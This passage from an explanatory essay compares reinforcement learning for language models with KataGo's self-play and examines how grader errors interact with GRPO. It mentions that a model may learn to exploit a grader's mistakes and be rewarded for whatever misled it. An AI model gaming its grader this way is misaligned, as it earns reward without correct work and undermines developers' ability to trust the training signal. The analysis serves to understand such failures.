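Correcting a rare failure might therefore take little information if the model already has the necessary skill. But 26 bytes can't store many unrelated corrections. The update probably improved the model's general approach to problems, and the experiment didn't test whether its rare failures disappeared.

### Where the comparison with board games fails

KataGo learned Go from its own games, while a language model starts with an enormous amount of human text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that this spares language models much of the exploration that game-playing agents need. The correct method may already be in the text, so reinforcement learning only has to make the model use it more often. Developers often add examples to fill gaps in the text, but they can only do this for gaps they know about.

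Most language model training also has no fixed opponent to beat, so exploitability has no direct equivalent. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong whether or not another player notices, so the reward is correct as long as the grader is correct. But no adversary is trained to steer the model towards its weaknesses, so the collection of problems determines which errors can appear.

Graders are also less reliable than the rules of Go. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the developers of DeepSeek-R1, who avoided neural-network graders in the early version because a model may learn to exploit the graders' mistakes. If a grader accepts the same wrong answer every time, the group is unanimous and GRPO does nothing to correct it. If the grader accepts it only sometimes, GRPO can reward the model for whatever misled the grader. A neural grader with the same misconception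 as the model would have the same problem as two Go players who share a blind spot.

Even simple graders make mistakes. DAPO rewrote problems to have whole-number answers because complicated formulas are hard to check automatically. It also found that penalising answers cut off for length can punish sound reasoning. Such mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. If a model fails 0.1% of the time and the grader wrongly rejects 0.1% of its correct answers, about half of the answers marked wrong are correct. In a group of 16 with one answer marked wrong, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.9 whether or not it is actually wrong.
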